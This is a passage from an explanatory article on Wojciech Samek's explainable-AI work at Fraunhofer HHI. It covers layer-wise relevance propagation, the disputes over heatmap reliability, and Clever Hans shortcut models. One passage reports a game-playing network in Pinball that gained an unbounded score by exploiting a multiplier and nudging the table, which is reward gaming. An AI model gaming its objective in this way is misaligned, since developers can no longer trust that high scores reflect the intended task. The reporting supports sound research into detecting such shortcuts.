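# Wojciech Samek and explainable AI research at Fraunhofer HHI

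## Wojciech Samek, his department and the leadership of Fraunhofer HHI, 2014 to 2026

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show why an AI model gave a particular output or what the model has learned. Wojciech Samek, a computer scientist, has worked on such methods since the mid-2010s. He heads the Artificial Intelligence department of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute for telecommunications and related technologies, and is a professor at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). His best-known work there is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that traces a neural network's output back to the parts of the input that influenced it.

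Such a method is needed because of the way neural networks learn. A programmer who writes a rule for recognising horses knows what the rule looks for, but nobody chooses the features that a network uses. The network receives thousands of labelled pictures, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Developers then measure its accuracy on pictures they kept back from training. A high score shows that the answers are right, but not which features they depend on. If many of the horse pictures in a collection carry the same copyright watermark, a network can do well by detecting the watermark, because the test pictures come from the same collection and carry it too. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* describes a real model that did this.

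Samek says in a press release on the science news service idw that a system must not only produce a correct result but also reach it in a correct way. He likes to compare AI models with aircraft. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Explainable AI*, he pointed out that an Airbus A340-600 has more than four million parts and that each goes through its own quality test. Engineers have had no comparable test for the individual parts of a neural network.

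### Networks, attributions and heatmaps

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training changes the weights. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and each later layer works on the outputs of the one before. The last layer produces a score for every possible answer ("horse", "rooster", "ship").

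If a network had a single layer and no fixed function at the end, its score would be a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and easy to explain because each term would be the contribution of one input. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) say in *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* that linear models are popular partly because they are this easy to interpret. The fixed function makes each input's contribution ambiguous. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and both inputs equal 1, so that the output is 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so each input seems to deserve credit for the whole output, and the two credits add up to 2. An explanation has to divide the output of 1 between the inputs, but the neuron's function doesn't determine how. A deep network has this problem at many neurons, which is why researchers can propose many different methods of explanation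 and disagree about which one is right.

An attribution is the result of such a division. It gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much that part contributed to the output. In the convention that Lapuschkin and colleagues use, a pixel's score is positive if it counts in favour of the answer in question and negative if it counts against it. Researchers usually draw the scores as colours over the image or text and call the picture a heatmap. Samek's homepage at Fraunhofer HHI, *Wojciech Samek*, includes an image that a network had classified as a rooster, and the heatmap highlights the bird's red comb and wattle.

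Attribution in this sense differs from sensitivity, which earlier methods measured. Sensitivity is the partial derivative of the output with respect to an input, or how much the score would move if a pixel changed slightly. In the linear sum above, the sensitivity to the first input is w₁, whereas its contribution is w₁x₁. A pixel with the value zero therefore contributes nothing to the sum, even if its weight is large and the score is very sensitive to it. Both quantities are useful, but a sensitivity map does not necessarily show what the network relied on in a particular image.

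### From brain signals to an AI department

Samek came to explainable AI from neuroscience. He studied computer science at Humboldt University of Berlin from 2004 to 2010, with periods at Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh, and spent part of 2009 as a visiting researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, according to Applied Machine Learning Days' *Wojciech Samek*. His doctoral thesis at TU Berlin, completed in 2014, dealt with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer interface translates these recordings into commands, but the statistics of the signal drift during use. Samek worked on spatial filters, or weighted combinations of the electrode signals, that are robust to this drift.

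He was also working on image recognition by then. The publication list on his Fraunhofer HHI homepage starts in 2009 with a paper on object classification. Two of its co-authors, Klaus-Robert Müller and Alexander Binder, later wrote the 2015 LRP paper with him. By then the three had been working on image classification together for about six years, at first with techniques older than deep learning. Several entries on the list up to 2011 carry the surname Wojcikiewicz, under which Samek then published.

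In 2014 Samek founded the Machine Learning group at HHI. It did not begin as a separate department. In the 2016 toolbox paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues listed the HHI authors under Video Coding and Analytics, which worked on video compression. This setting influenced the group's research. Besides explanation, the group took up neural network compression, which means shrinking a trained model so that it fits on a phone or can be sent over a network using less data. Compression has remained one of its main subjects.

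HHI later turned the group's field into a separate department, headed by Samek. BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, announced the change and said its aim was to move research on explainable AI and network compression into industry. HHI most probably founded the department in early 2021. BIFOLD has existed only since January 2020, and a news item of 24 March 2021 in BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek* already lists him as head of the department. Fraunhofer HHI (2024) also reported that Sebastian Lapuschkin, a member of the group since its early years, has led the explainability group since 2021, which is consistent with that date.

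TU Berlin appointed Samek Professor of Machine Learning and Communications from 1 May 2022. In a BIFOLD interview about the appointment, *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*, he said that he used explanations to improve models and make them more robust, and that he hoped eventually to use them to build mechanisms for checking AI models. This is more demanding than drawing heatmaps. A plausible heatmap may satisfy a curious user, but an inspector who has to pass or fail a model needs to know that the heatmap is correct.

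He still holds both posts. He is also a fellow of BIFOLD and of the Berlin unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. In 2025 he received a Highly Cited Researcher award, a best paper award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society and another from the journal *Information Fusion*. The *Information Fusion* award went to a manifesto on open problems in explainable AI, which Samek co-authored and Fraunhofer HHI describes as a roadmap for the field.

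### The department and its groups

The department has three research groups. Samek and Lapuschkin lead Explainable Artificial Intelligence. Jackie Ma leads Applied Machine Learning, which develops and evaluates network designs for practical tasks. Karsten Müller (not Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin) leads Efficient Deep Learning, which works on compression and on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central computer. Limited bandwidth constrains federated learning because the devices must exchange updates to the model. On Samek's homepage, Fraunhofer HHI reports methods that reduce the traffic from the devices by a factor of more than 10,000 without significantly slowing the training.

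These subjects overlap more than the division suggests. In 2021, Lapuschkin, Samek and others published a paper on pruning by explaining, which uses relevance scores the researchers had devised to explain a network's decisions to identify which parts of the network can be removed. Medical research also spans the department. Samek helped to publish a large open collection of electrocardiograms in 2020, and Lapuschkin has published papers on tissue images, dentistry, human gait and the ageing brain.

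In March 2026, Fraunhofer HHI listed 26 members of the explainability group besides its two heads. They included Reduan Achtibat and Maximilian Dreyer, who were first authors on two of the group's main papers since 2023.

Samek describes himself on his homepage as "jointly heading" the department, which implies a second head. Fraunhofer HHI's *People and Contact* lists only Samek as head of the department, alongside Thomas Wiegand as executive director of the whole institute. The most likely explanation is that "jointly" refers to the explainability group, which Samek leads with Lapuschkin. His BIFOLD profile uses the same phrase for the department and the group together.

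### The collaborators

HHI and TU Berlin developed LRP in partnership, and HHI credits the work to a team led by Klaus-Robert Müller and Samek. Müller holds the chair of machine learning at TU Berlin and is a director of BIFOLD. According to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, he took his first degree in mathematical physics and his doctorate in theoretical computer science, both at Karlsruhe, and from 1995 to 2008 headed a data analysis department at a Berlin research institute that became part of Fraunhofer in 2001. In 2010, before LRP, he co-wrote a paper that used the sensitivity approach to explain individual classification decisions.

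Many of these people are connected through BIFOLD, an AI research centre at TU Berlin with the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, as a partner. In July 2022, BIFOLD moved from project grants to permanent funding by the federal government and the State of Berlin, according to TU Berlin's *Multi-million funding for AI research "made in Berlin"* (2022).

Grégoire Montavon has supplied much of the mathematics. He received his doctorate in machine learning from TU Berlin in 2013 and is now a professor at the Charité and a research group lead at BIFOLD (BIFOLD, *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*). His first-author paper on deep Taylor decomposition, which gives a theoretical account of LRP, won the 2020 best paper award of the journal *Pattern Recognition*. Newcomers may know him better from the tutorial *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller,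 2017).

The fourth name appears in two forms. Sebastian Bach, the first author of the 2015 LRP paper, and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person. Little work on the subject appears under the name Bach after 2016. Lapuschkin's own publication list at Fraunhofer HHI includes the 2015 paper, with "Bach S" as first author. A study of how to evaluate heatmaps also lists Sebastian Bach among its authors in the 2015 preprint and Lapuschkin in the same place in the 2017 journal version. Someone who counts Bach and Lapuschkin as two researchers may mistake a follow-up by the method's first author for independent support.

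### Who runs Fraunhofer HHI

HHI belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German organisation for applied research. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Annual Report 2021* describes the organisation's focus as developing key technologies and enabling business and industry to commercialise them. Its institutes get part of their funding from public money and part from contracts. In Samek's field, the German research ministry, the German Research Foundation and a Korean government programme paid for part of the work on the 2016 LRP software, which the researchers released free of charge. The AI department also offers contract research and product development, and Fraunhofer HHI's clients include companies of all sizes and government bodies.

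Fraunhofer HHI has an interest in promoting the expertise it sells, so its descriptions of its own standing warrant some caution. In 2024, for instance, it called itself a global leader in explainable AI when the newspaper *Handelsblatt* placed Samek and Lapuschkin among Germany's top AI researchers. The ranking drew on patents, publications and citations, which measure how much the two produce and how widely others use it. A method can do well on all three while experts still disagree about whether its explanations are accurate.

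Thomas Wiegand has been an executive director of HHI since 2014, when Samek founded his group. He is an electrical engineer who also holds the chair of Image Communication at TU Berlin and became known for his work on video compression. According to Fraunhofer HHI, more than one billion devices use technologies he helped to develop. Samek has said that his collaboration with Wiegand considerably influenced an international standard for compressing neural networks. Wiegand has also co-authored several of the department's papers on explainable AI, and he chaired a United Nations focus group on AI for health from 2018 to 2023.

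For years Wiegand shared the leadership with Martin Schell, whose field was photonics, the technology of generating and steering light, for example to transmit data. At an event in Berlin in February 2026, HHI paid tribute to the departing Schell, and Wiegand presented a new structure with three core areas: video and artificial intelligence, communication and networks, and photonics. Fraunhofer HHI's *Digital sovereignty, secure AI, strong capital city research* (2026) describes the change as a way to pool expertise, and Wiegand said that hardware and software are growing closer together. Samek's field now shares a core area with video, as it shared a department with video when he started, but the AI department has kept its name and its head. In June 2026 Fraunhofer HHI still named Wiegand as its executive director, with no second director.

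## Layer-wise relevance propagation, 2015, and the dispute over its reliability

The paper behind the group's reputation, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, appeared in *PLOS ONE* in July 2015. In it, Bach, Binder, Montavon, Frederick Klauschen, Müller and Samek set out to divide a classifier's output score among the pixels of an image, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score. They applied the idea to neural networks and to an older kind of image classifier that counts recurring local patterns.

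### Conservation and the basic rule

LRP treats the output score as the relevance of the output neuron. It divides that relevance among the neurons that feed into the output neuron, then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The conservation principle requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the output score.

Conservation alone doesn't determine the division. A procedure could give the entire score to the first pixel of every image and still satisfy it, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out. LRP therefore also needs a propagation rule. Under the basic rule, neuron j receives from each neuron k above it a part of k's relevance, in proportion to what j contributed to k's input:

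R_j = Σ_k [ a_j·w_jk / Σ_j (a_j·w_jk) ] · R_k

Here a_j is the output of neuron j, w_jk is the weight between j and k, and R is relevance.

A small example network has two inputs, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and two hidden neurons, which compute h1 = x1 + x2 = 3 and h2 = x1 − x2 = 1. Both neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero. The output is 2·h1 − h2 = 5. The relevance of each hidden neuron is its contribution to this output, which is 6 for h1 and −1 for h2. The input x1 supplied two thirds of h1's sum, so it receives 4 of the 6, and x2 receives the other 2. For h2, x1 contributed 2 and x2 contributed −1, so the relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x1 and 1 for x2. In total, x1 gets 4 − 2 = 2 and x2 gets 2 + 1 = 3.

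Multiplying the gradient by the input is a shorter way to get the same numbers. Near this input the output equals x1 + 3·x2, so the gradient is 1 for x1 and 3 for x2, and multiplying by the inputs gives 2 and 3. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie*, their critique of LRP and related methods, that the basic rule always gives the gradient times the input in ReLU networks.

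### How new LRP was

LRP was a general technique for explaining a classifier's decisions, as Fraunhofer HHI says, but earlier methods could also explain single decisions. Müller had helped to introduce gradient maps, also called sensitivity maps, in 2010, and they work for any model with a gradient. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had also published deconvolution, which runs an image network backwards to find the patterns that activated it.

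The LRP researchers objected that gradient maps measure sensitivity rather than contribution. According to Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, deconvolution was designed for one family of networks and discards negative evidence. It also uses image-specific information only in pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. In a digit-recognition network without such layers, the LRP heatmap followed a digit when it was slightly rotated, but the deconvolution heatmap did not.

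LRP was arguably the first broadly applicable method for dividing a deep network's whole score among an image's pixels, but parts of it had precedents. Bach and colleagues cite an earlier exact decomposition for one special type of classifier, and in ReLU networks LRP's basic rule amounts to multiplying an existing gradient map by the image. Much of LRP's novelty was in the conservation principle and the other rules.

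### The epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules

The basic rule works badly when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 2 and −1.99. Their sum is 0.01, so the rule assigns relevances of 200 and −199, then passes these huge values back towards the pixels.

Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by adding a small constant ε, or subtracting it if the denominator is negative. This limits the relevance values, but some relevance is lost at every step, so the heatmap no longer adds up to the score. The alpha-beta rule avoids that loss by handling positive and negative contributions separately. It divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α + β = 1. Users can choose how much weight to give contrary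 evidence, or ignore it by setting α = 1 and β = 0.

The gamma rule dates from 2019. It multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ and then proceeds like the basic rule. This favours positive contributions, which makes near-cancellation rarer and heatmaps less noisy, but it doesn't discard the negative ones. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0. For the neuron above, the rules give these results:

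| Rule | Relevance for the contribution of 2 | Relevance for the contribution of −1.99 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 200 | −199 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.01 | 100 | −99.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of rule also affects the result when nothing cancels. In the small network, γ = 1 turns the output weight of 2 into 4, so the hidden neurons' contributions become 12 and −1. Their relevances are 12/11 and −1/11 of 5, or about 5.45 and −0.45. x1 and x2 still split h1's relevance two to one, while their contributions to h2 become 4 and −1. In total, x1 receives about 3.03 and x2 about 1.97. These still add up to 5, but x1 now receives more relevance than x2, the reverse of the result under the basic rule.

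Researchers often mix rules within one network. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), for example, Binder, Weber and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers of an image network and used the basic rule in its final layers. Transformers later needed their own rules.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues, who were mostly the same people, conceded that the choice among the rules had been "mainly heuristic" and looked for a derivation. They started from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slope at a nearby point. They wanted that point to be a root point, an input similar to the real one but with a score of zero. For a photograph of a building, this could be the photograph with the building blurred out. Each pixel's relevance is then the slope at the root point times the difference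 between the pixel's actual value and its value there.

Good root points are hard to find for a whole network. The search is slow, and Bach and colleagues had warned that it can end at an image people can't distinguish from the original. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately, because root points are much easier to find for a single neuron.

The neuron h2 = x1 − x2, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, illustrates the procedure. Its value is 1, and it has many root points. With the root point (0, 0), x1 gets 2 and x2 gets −1, as under the basic rule. The root point (1, 1) is reached by lowering only x1, the input that raises the neuron's value. With this point, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, as under alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0. With the nearest root point, (1.5, 1.5), each input gets 0.5.

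The derivation requires choosing a root point instead of a rule. Montavon and colleagues narrowed that choice by requiring that no pixel have negative relevance, which assumes that nothing in the image counts against the class. For layers that follow a ReLU, their method uses the rule that keeps only positive contributions. The theory therefore most clearly supports a rule that ignores evidence against the class, and critics later concentrated on that rule.

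### Deleting the most relevant pixels

A faithful heatmap marks the pixels the score depends on, so removing them should make the score fall quickly. Bach and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by inverting the most relevant pixels first. The score for the correct digit fell sharply, and threes turned into eights. Inverting pixels with relevance near zero had little effect.

Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs, in work that reached its journal version in 2017. They took 5,040 images from each of three collections and divided every image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels. Following the order given by the heatmap, they replaced the top 100 squares one after another with random colours, until 15.7% of the image was gone. They repeated this ten times to even out chance. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average fall in the score over all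 steps:

AOPC = average over images of [ 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k (f(x₀) − f(x_k)) ]

Here f(x₀) is the score for the intact image, f(x_k) is the score after k replacements, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L, the total number of replacements. A higher value means the heatmap found more important regions.

LRP scored highest on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of alpha-beta. Deconvolution was next. Gradient maps came last, and on one collection of scenes they did worse than a random order. LRP's heatmaps were also the least noisy, judging by their compressed size. As JPEG files they averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes, against 22 to 25 for gradient maps. LRP's inventors ran this comparison themselves and included only two rival methods, but they used other researchers' networks unchanged and did not tune LRP's settings for the test.

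A bigger weakness is that patches of random colour don't occur in ordinary photographs, so the score may fall because the network has lost important evidence or because the picture has become strange. Binder and colleagues concede this, and they also acknowledge that different replacements give different measurements. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem by retraining the network on the altered images. Sixt and colleagues report that two well-known gradient-based methods did worse than a random order in that version of the test.

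Deletion can also fail to separate two explanations. In the small network, setting either x1 or x2 to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2, so the test can't show whether the basic rule or the gamma rule ranks the inputs correctly. Researchers still haven't agreed on a better measure. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, call the common tests "very crude" and sometimes incorrect. They would instead measure the error between an attribution and the output it should account for. But both attributions in the small network account for the output exactly, so this measure would not separate them either.

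### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heatmaps by changing the network instead of the image. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains its decisions should change. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced the same pictures throughout. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a software bug had exaggerated this effect in the early layers.

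Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but they did test gradient times input, and that result also applies to LRP's basic rule. The outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores had become unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor guide. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces similar pictures.

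Sixt and colleagues tested LRP directly and explained why some of its rules fail. With α = 1 and β = 0, h1 in the small network passes two thirds of its relevance to x1, and h2 passes all of its relevance to x1, so x1 gets at least two thirds of the total however the output layer divides it between h1 and h2. If the output were 2·h1 − 5·h2, the score would be 1, and gradient times input would be −6 for x1 and 7 for x2. x1 would then count heavily against the result, but the rule would still give it twice as much relevance as x2. In a deep network, each additional layer narrows the range of possible heatmaps. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the range shrinks towards a single pattern, which the later layers can only strengthen or weaken.

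Sixt and colleagues' measurements on two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, agree with the proof. They replaced the relevances in a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and passed both down through the earlier layers. For most of the rules they tested, including the common setting α = 2 and β = −1, the two results became almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). In one image, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly the same. Using the basic rule in the final layers changed the strength of whole regions in VGG-16 but not the detail within them, and the problem remained in ResNet-50. The basic rule did not have the problem when used on its own. They add that the flaw may do little harm where simple local features are enough, as in detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans.

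Binder and colleagues, including Samek, replied that the randomisation test is flawed. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better in a deletion test than the gradient methods that do well under randomisation. They give two reasons for the conflict. First, the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps falls to almost zero when the heatmaps are random noise, so a noisy method scores very well under randomisation without explaining anything. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, for example, no upper layer can make it relevant. ResNets also have shortcuts that carry signals past individual layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer in one of them, the class scores stayed close to their old values, in which case a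 faithful heatmap should hardly change.

Binder and colleagues' reply makes a convincing case against using the test to rank methods. They accept it only as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) support this caution in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They found that the test's results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the task is designed to control for this.

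The reply does not overturn the proof by Sixt and colleagues, and the heatmaps for the cat and the spaniel came from an unrandomised network. A heatmap that hardly depends on the class can't show why the network chose that class. The critics are right about this for α = 1 and β = 0, and their measurements are strong evidence against other common alpha-beta settings. The objection doesn't apply to the basic rule, but that rule's heatmaps are noisy, as gradients are. The gamma rule falls between the two. The proof doesn't cover it because it keeps some negative contributions, but it could still fail, since alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = −1 also keeps them and failed.

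Researchers have recently moved from defending or rejecting such heatmaps to studying what they measure. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the heatmaps' behaviour seems odd because people read them as giving a score for each input, when they represent the input information that the network used. If so, a relevance of 3 does not mean that a pixel contributed 3 to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes failed randomisation tests to modifications of the backward rules, and recommends that researchers state such choices before interpreting a heatmap.

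### The missing definition of correctness

All these tests assume that people know what a correct attribution would be. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues dispute that in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024). They argue that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and never define the problem it should solve, so importance ends up meaning whatever the algorithm computes. Montavon and colleagues made a similar point in 2015 but didn't consider it a fault. They thought it was impossible to list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, so the choice of algorithm had to determine the rest.

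Haufe and colleagues support the objection with suppressor variables, which carry no information about the target but help a model remove irrelevant variation from another variable. For instance, blood pressure may indicate a disease that is unrelated to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may still use age to correct the reading.

Their simplest example has a target Y, an unrelated variable X2, and a measurement X1 = Y − X2. The best model adds the two variables and recovers Y exactly. If Y = 1 and X2 = 3, then X1 = −2, and LRP's basic rule gives −2 to X1 and 3 to X2. X2 gets the larger score even though it is unrelated to Y. This result would pass a deletion test, because the model's answer is wrong without X2. Many other attribution methods assign the same scores, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on a formula from game theory.

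Samek and colleagues had already answered this criticism in 2015, arguing that a heatmap represents the classifier's view and need not match human expectations. The model does add X2, so a faithful account of its arithmetic should include X2. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to describe the model's calculation, but weaker when people use heatmaps to discover causes of disease or to reject a model for relying on the wrong feature. Haufe and colleagues also question whether the model in their example "uses" X2 in any ordinary sense, because in the data a change in X2 always brings an opposite change in X1 and the output stays the same.

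Müller, one of LRP's inventors, worked with Pieter-Jan Kindermans and others on an early attempt at a solution. In 2018 they showed that LRP can mislead even for linear models when the inputs contain noise, and proposed PatternAttribution, which estimates the signal from the training data. It correctly handles both suppressor examples by Haufe and colleagues, who nevertheless report that it performs poorly on non-linear benchmarks. Sixt and colleagues found that it, too, loses the influence of later layers.

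The objection therefore still holds for any use that needs a link between the highlighted feature and the real world. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define each question formally and then test methods on artificial data with known answers. Work from 2026 partly addresses this. Cui and Fan want researchers to state the baseline for every explanation, the input against which contributions are measured, because a network still returns scores above zero for a completely black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* provides a checklist of what to report. Either proposal would clarify what a relevance score means, but a fully documented score can still highlight a suppressor.

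## Models that cheat, and standards for testing AI, 2018 to 2026

The group's best-known finding depends little on the fine details of heatmaps, whose reliability critics of LRP dispute. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (*Nature Communications*, 2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used heatmaps to look for models that gave right answers for a wrong reason, then altered the images to check their suspicions. Such models are called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up on subtle cues from its owner.

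### The horse pictures and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image in a long list of statistics and classifies the list. Both did very well on the test pictures, including those of horses, but their heatmaps for some horse pictures were almost entirely different. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horse pictures. It had gone unnoticed because people rarely look through such a large collection picture by picture.

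When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier could no longer recognise the horse, while the network's decision barely changed. They also pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which the classifier had correctly labelled as a car, and it then labelled the photograph "horse". Most objections to LRP do not undermine the finding, because the researchers used the heatmap only to decide where to look, and the changed answers are evidence whether or not the relevance scores were accurate.

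The study also covered neural networks trained to play Atari video games. In Pinball, the heatmaps for a network with a very high score showed no relevance on the flippers. The network moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the virtual table so that the ball scored indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong pushes. The network did maximise the score, so whether it cheated depends on what the developers wanted. In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the heatmaps showed a strategy that human players also use. Relevance concentrated on the ball at first, later on the paddle as well, and finally on the corners, where the network had learned to dig tunnels through the wall.

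### Spectral relevance analysis

Finding these cases required a person to study individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person has to inspect only a few from each.

The procedure first computes an LRP heatmap for every image in a class, such as horses. It then shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them comparable and speeds up the calculation. Next, it applies spectral clustering. In its simplest form, this method uses a table W of the similarity between each pair of heatmaps and a diagonal table D of each heatmap's total similarity to the rest, and calculates L = D − W. If the heatmaps fall into k groups that have nothing in common with each other, exactly k of the eigenvalues of L are zero.

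Real groups overlap slightly, so SpRAy looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called the eigengap. For example, among four heatmaps, the first two might have a similarity of 1, as might the last two, with the only link between the pairs being a similarity of 0.1 between the second and third. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. An optional last step draws the heatmaps as points on a map, with similar ones close together.

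SpRAy works on heatmaps because a classifier can give similar pictures the same label for different reasons. It found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognize horses: looking for a horse with its rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other surroundings of horse riding. The tag probably forms two groups because resizing pictures of different shapes to the same size puts it in different places. SpRAy can't show which strategies are acceptable. A hurdle is real evidence that a horse is nearby, but a classifier that depends on hurdles will miss horses in a field.

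The method also found a shortcut in the neural network that had done well on the horses. This network accepts only square images, so the developers had padded the edges of images that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this.

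### The same fault in models trained without labels

A shortcut in a horse classifier affects only the task of recognizing horses. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model that others have trained on huge collections of data without labels for any particular task. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and developers train small classifiers on these representations. A shortcut in the foundation model can then pass into every classifier that uses it.

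Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, including Samek, Müller and Montavon, looked for such shortcuts in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. In their main medical example, they trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays using representations from PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. All 342 positive images came from a mixed collection on GitHub, which also supplied 193 negative ones. The other 2,597 negative images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

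The classifier reached an accuracy of 88.6% on the test images. It got every NIH image right, but on the GitHub images its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 75.2%. It raised a false alarm for 10 of the 25 COVID-negative images from GitHub, or 40%. This is a clear warning, but with so few images the percentage is only a rough estimate of the error rate.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. The model represents each image as a list of numbers, and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. BiLRP uses LRP to divide each number among the parts of its image, then multiplies the shares. Suppose one number is 3, with 2 from the writing on the X-ray and 1 from the lungs, and the matching number is 4, with 3 from the writing and 1 from the lungs. Their product, 12, splits into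 6 for writing with writing, 1 for lungs with lungs, and 5 for the two mixed pairs. In the pairs of COVID-19 images that the researchers show, the similarity came from text annotations on both images.

PubMedCLIP is based on CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with captions, and CLIP had the same problem. It treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text raised the accuracy with the logo to 85.0%. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, didn't have the logo problem, but they responded to people in pictures of fish. On pictures that all contained people, their accuracy dropped by 3.6 and 7.5 percentage points.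 Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method causes these faults more than the data does.

In their factory example, a model looked for defective products by comparing each new picture with pictures of faultless ones. Heatmaps showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input slightly before the comparison solved most of the problem.

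Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that these effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, or learning without labels. That claim is too strong for the factory example, because *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported the effect in every defect-spotting model it tested. Their results for foundation models are newer, and more important because so many other systems depend on those models.

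### Correcting medical models

Finding a shortcut is of limited use if the only remedy is to start again. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, with Samek and Lapuschkin as senior authors, tested Reveal2Revise, a cycle of finding the shortcut, describing it in terms of the model's internal representations, correcting the model and measuring again. They tested it on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms.

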